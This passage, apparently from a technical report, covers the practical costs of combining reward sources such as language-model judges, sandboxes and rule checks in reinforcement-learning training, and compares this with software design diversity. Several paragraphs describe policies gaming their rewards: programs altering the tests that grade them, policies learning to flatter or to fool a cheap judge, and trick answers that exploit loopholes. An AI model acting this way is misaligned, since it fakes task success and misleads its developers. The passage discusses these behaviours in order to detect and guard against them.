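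Rare delays are a problem too. If one call in 10,000 hangs, about eight will hang in a step with 80,000 calls, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 3,000. Almost every step would then last until the hanging calls time out. Rao and Callison-Burch raised their time limit from 60 seconds to 600 for a later run with more expensive judges, and two requests still hung. The Qwen team called its judge asynchronously, so the system could do other work while it waited.

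Programs that the policy writes need a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access. Without one, a program could run forever, delete files or alter the tests that grade it. If 300 of the 1,000 prompts ask for code and each program's tests take ten seconds, a step needs 6 hours and 40 minutes of processor time, or four minutes on 100 processors. Someone also has to maintain the programming languages and libraries in the sandbox. An overloaded machine can push a correct program past its time limit, and the rule-based check then wrongly fails it.

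### Missing scores and changing judges

DeepSeek returned nothing for 9 of 5,003 verdicts. At that rate, 80,000 calls would produce about 144 failures per step, and the developer has to decide what reward those answers get. The wrong default is easy to miss. Rao and Callison-Burch's software recorded failed calls on pass/fail criteria as "not met", and their scoring counted three of those failures as real verdicts.

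The Qwen team gives an answer a judge score of 0 when the judge fails to return a usable score, although the lowest real score is 5. Suppose a group contains eight equally good answers that pass the check. Seven get 20 from the judge and a reward of 20.5. The judge call for the eighth fails, so its reward is 2.5. The eighth answer is then 15.75 points below the group's average of 18.25, so training strongly discourages a good answer. If calls for long answers time out more often, the policy will learn to write shorter answers even if longer ones are just as good.

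It would be safer to retry the call and, if that fails, to give the answer the average reward of the others in its group, as the Berkeley team's drop rule does. A score of zero does have the advantage of punishing a policy for writing text that stops the judge from returning a valid score. The average would neither encourage nor discourage such text.

Commercial judges also restrict what a developer can control:

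- **Hidden probabilities.** Confidence weighting, which the Berkeley team used for pairs of judges, needs the probability of each possible rating, and only some vendors provide it.
- **Forced randomness.** OpenAI fixes Luna's temperature at 1.0, so its output varies. When Luna judged 82 cases twice, it gave the same verdict on 71.
- **Names without versions.** Most of the model names in the study carry no date, so a vendor can replace the model behind a name. Some of the team's runs took place eight days apart, and they could not rule out that an update caused part of the difference in results.
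- **Changing suppliers.** The team reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. On most of the material, it spread them over 11 companies. Its bill was 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price in one run and 1.70 times in another.

These problems are minor in a study that takes a few days. In a training run lasting weeks, a change of judge would change the reward halfway through, and the developer might mistake the jump in scores for learning. Running a fixed version of an open-weight judge avoids this, but the developer has to pay for and operate the hardware.

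### Tracing a bad behaviour to its source

If a policy trained on one reward model starts flattering users, the developer knows which scorer to examine. With four sources, the most reliable test is to retrain the policy four more times, leaving out a different source each time. Testing every combination takes up to 16 runs. Few developers run these tests on large models. Meta, for example, removed all its judges at once rather than one at a time.

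A cheaper method is to store every source's score for every answer, not just the total. The developer can then look at prompts where only some answers flatter the user and check which source scores those answers higher. This identifies the source that rewards flattery now, but it can't show whether the policy would have learned to flatter without that source. It also finds nothing if the sources are equally wrong about an answer.

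Each source also has its own loopholes, and closing them adds maintenance work. The Qwen team has to maintain separate judge instructions for each of seven kinds of computer environment, as well as the code that isolates the policy's prediction for grading. A change to any of these can alter the judge's scores, so the developer has to recheck their scale after each change. A fix for one exploit can also reopen another, so it helps to keep a collection of known trick answers and run them through every source after a change.

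### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to cut costs is to run a source only where it applies, as the Meta and Qwen teams did with their rule-based checks. The order of the sources can also reduce costs. In a gate, an answer that fails the unit tests gets no reward whatever the judge's score, so the judge need not grade it. If half of the 2,400 programs in the example fail their tests, this avoids 12,000 of the 80,000 judge calls. An average needs every score, so no calls can be skipped. If the judge is used to rescue good answers that a program rejects, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, it can skip the answers the program accepts.

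Asking about all criteria in one call reduces the cost by less than it reduces the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, it cut Luna's and Gemini's costs by a little under half and DeepSeek's by about a fifth. The judges still reasoned about each criterion and explained each verdict, and this output made up 60% of Gemini's bill when it judged criteria separately. Separate calls keep a judge's overall impression of an answer from affecting its verdict on every criterion. Asking the judges to reason harder doubled Gemini's cost but did not change the study's main conclusions.

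A cascade saves more. If Jev graded all 80,000 criteria and passed the 30% it was least sure about to Gemini, a step would cost about $100 instead of $329. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed their recorded verdicts to estimate what it would cost for a cascade to match the best language-model judge. The table gives that cost as a share of the judge's for five of their nine sets of material.

| Material | Jev grades first | Decider grades first |
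|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Medical chatbot replies | 15.6% | 97.3% |
| Assistant replies | 35.6% | 0.4% |
| Whole dialogues | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| Learner essays | 99.8% | 0.3% |

On learner essays, Jev was as likely to be wrong when it was confident as when it was not, so a cascade had to pass on nearly every essay. The Decider graded the essays better than any of the language models, so its cascade had to pass on very few. A developer can't know which case applies without human labels for the task.

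Cascades with Jev cost less than half as much as the best language-model judge on seven of the nine sets, and cascades with the Decider did so on six. When the language models graded whole rubrics in one call, which lowered their cost, both kinds of cascade fell below half the cost on only four sets. The estimates leave out the cases that a decision model declines to grade, which a working cascade would also have to pass on.

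Cascades improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. With cut-offs set on one half of the material and tested on the other, cascades that started with Jev were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

A cascade has a further weakness in training, because a policy that learns to fool the cheap judge will produce answers that the judge is confident about, and the cascade never passes those on. The developer should therefore also recheck a random share of the confident verdicts. People or an exact check should do this where possible, because language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes.

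Auditing at checkpoints is the easiest way to save reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers read 600 random answers after every 25th step of the 500-step run. Each audit takes 50 hours, so the 20 audits take 1,000 hours, instead of the 3,333 needed to review 1% of the answers from every step. Each audit also has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1 of 200 answers, compared with 33% for the 80 answers from a single step. However, the policy can exploit a loophole for up to 25 steps before an audit, so the developer has to save each checkpoint to be able to go back to it.

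### What extra program versions bought

Software engineers have long weighed the cost of extra versions against their benefit. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) asks whether independently written programs make a system more reliable, and whether another design would do so at lower cost. In the NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, the average group of three failed only four times less often than a single version, a modest return if three versions cost about three times as much to write as one. In a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the average group failed about 13 times less often, largely because the programs were better and had fewer faults in common.

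More testing can be a better use of the money. In the Iowa experiment, 7 of 12 versions had no known faults after the first acceptance test, and 11 of 12 had none after the second. Let p be the share of fault-free versions, and assume pessimistically that all the faulty ones fail together. A group of three then works if at least two of its members are fault-free, which has probability

p²(3 − 2p).

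If three versions of a program each have an independent 7/12 chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two are fault-free is 62%, although Bishop's table gives 68%. A single version that had passed the second test had a 92% chance of being fault-free. If a group needs at least two fault-free versions to work, testing one program again therefore helped more than adding two programs. Real groups do better than 62%, because versions with different faults can outvote each other.

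Extra versions also take work to coordinate. The 20 NASA teams asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification, about 3,000 in total. Teams in the Iowa experiment averaged 11. Bishop's explanation is that a good initial specification keeps the coordinator from becoming overloaded.

An unclear specification also leaves faults that testing tends to miss. In a German experiment with three reactor-shutdown programs, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. For a panel of AI judges, correcting an unclear rubric may help more than paying for another judge. Writing a separate rubric for each judge creates another risk, because two rubrics could conflict and no answer could then satisfy both. Bishop warns that different specifications for the same program may likewise not be equivalent.
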